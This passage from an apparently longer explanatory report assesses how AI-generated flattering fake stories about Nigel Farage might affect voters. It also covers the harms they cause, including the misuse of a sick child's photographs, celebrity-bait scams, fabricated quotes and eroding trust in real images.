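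The sample would have to be large. If *σ* is the standard deviation of people's feelings about Farage, *δ* the smallest change worth detecting and *ρ* the correlation between a person's feelings before and after, an 80% chance of detecting the change requires roughly

*n* = 15.7 × *σ*² × (1 − *ρ*²) / *δ*²

people in each group. Suppose *σ* is 30 points on a 100-point scale and *δ* is 2 points. Without the earlier measurement, the researchers would need about 3,500 people per group. If they have it and *ρ* is 0.9, they would need about 670, or 3,350 for all five groups. Testing fans and opponents separately would take more.

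### Why false praise might matter, and why it might not

Flattering stories could make readers like a politician more through familiarity, since people tend to feel warmer towards names and faces they have seen often. Farage has been famous for decades and probably has little to gain from more exposure. Rupert Lowe or Zia Yusuf, who appeared in a few of the British stories, might gain more.

A reader could also forget the details of a story but keep a vague impression that Farage is good to animals. The results for Chris make this plausible, even for some readers who knew the story was false when they read it.

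A story can make its subject look popular even to readers who don't believe it. Somebody who laughs at the dog story can still see 40,000 likes underneath it and conclude that Farage has many admirers, which might make supporting him feel more normal. This is conjecture, since nobody seems to have tested it with these posts.

The stories probably change few views, mainly because they mostly reach existing fans. Incerti and colleagues cite earlier research that found a similar problem with Chinese state television, which was most persuasive to the people least likely to choose to watch it. Fans also see each picture for only a few seconds, which is very little compared with everything else they see about Farage. Many of the stories are hard to believe, and in the four experiments in *Truth Wins*, messages that people or AI models had written to be true were more persuasive than ones written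 to be false.

The audience shrinks at each step. Suppose 900,000 people see the dog story and a third of them don't already support Farage. If half of that third read it, a fifth of those readers believe it and 1% of the believers switch their vote to him, he gains 300 votes across the country. Every figure is a guess, and the answer could easily be ten times too high or too low. Even 3,000 votes would rarely matter unless they were concentrated in a few close constituencies, though hundreds of such stories might add up to more.

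### Harm to other people

The stories can do harm even if they never change a vote. The clearest victims are the family of the boy with leukaemia whose photographs somebody used for the "final wish" story about Farage. According to The London Economic's *Viral picture of Nigel Farage with child cancer patient debunked*, one version drew more than 15,000 interactions, with a caption in which doctors and nurses "broke down in tears". The misuse of the photographs is well documented, and it is fairly safe to infer that it distressed the family.

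There is good evidence that AI pictures and celebrity bait have led people into scams, such as the fake prizes that Meta traced to Nigeria. The evidence that the Farage pages do this is weaker. The "click-driven websites" that UK Defence Journal found behind one page waste readers' time but aren't necessarily fraudulent, and nobody has documented a Farage fan losing money through them. Any link between these pages and fake charities is conjecture.

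Fabricated stories have forced Micky Dolenz to tell fans that he wasn't in hospital and Pauline Hanson to tell supporters that she hadn't collapsed. An invented opinion, like the one about transgender athletes that a page attributed to the swimmer Mollie O'Callaghan, can be worse than an invented illness. Even invented generosity, which seems harmless by comparison, might hurt a politician if voters learn that the donation never happened and blame the politician for the lie. No study seems to have checked whether voters do this.

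False good news could also make people doubt real good news. In Kim and Kim's experiment, people mistook about 14% of the real photographs for AI-made ones. If a tenth of the pictures in someone's feed were AI-made, and they judged both real and AI-made pictures as accurately as those participants did, about 60% of the pictures they took for AI would be real. People may also be getting more suspicious. In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation*, 70% of those who judged everyday scenes and 89% of those who judged sensitive ones said they leaned towards AI when they couldn't decide.

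Some of this doubt is partisan. WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* describes experiments from 2020 in which partisans tended to dismiss real footage as fake if it embarrassed a politician from their own party. Politicians can also exploit doubt. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) found that people gave higher leadership ratings to a politician who falsely called a real scandal video a deepfake than to one who apologised.

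None of these experiments tested whether reading invented stories about kind politicians makes people doubt true ones. If it does, some of the harm will fall on real animal shelters, whose appeals for money already look a lot like the story about the 47 dogs.
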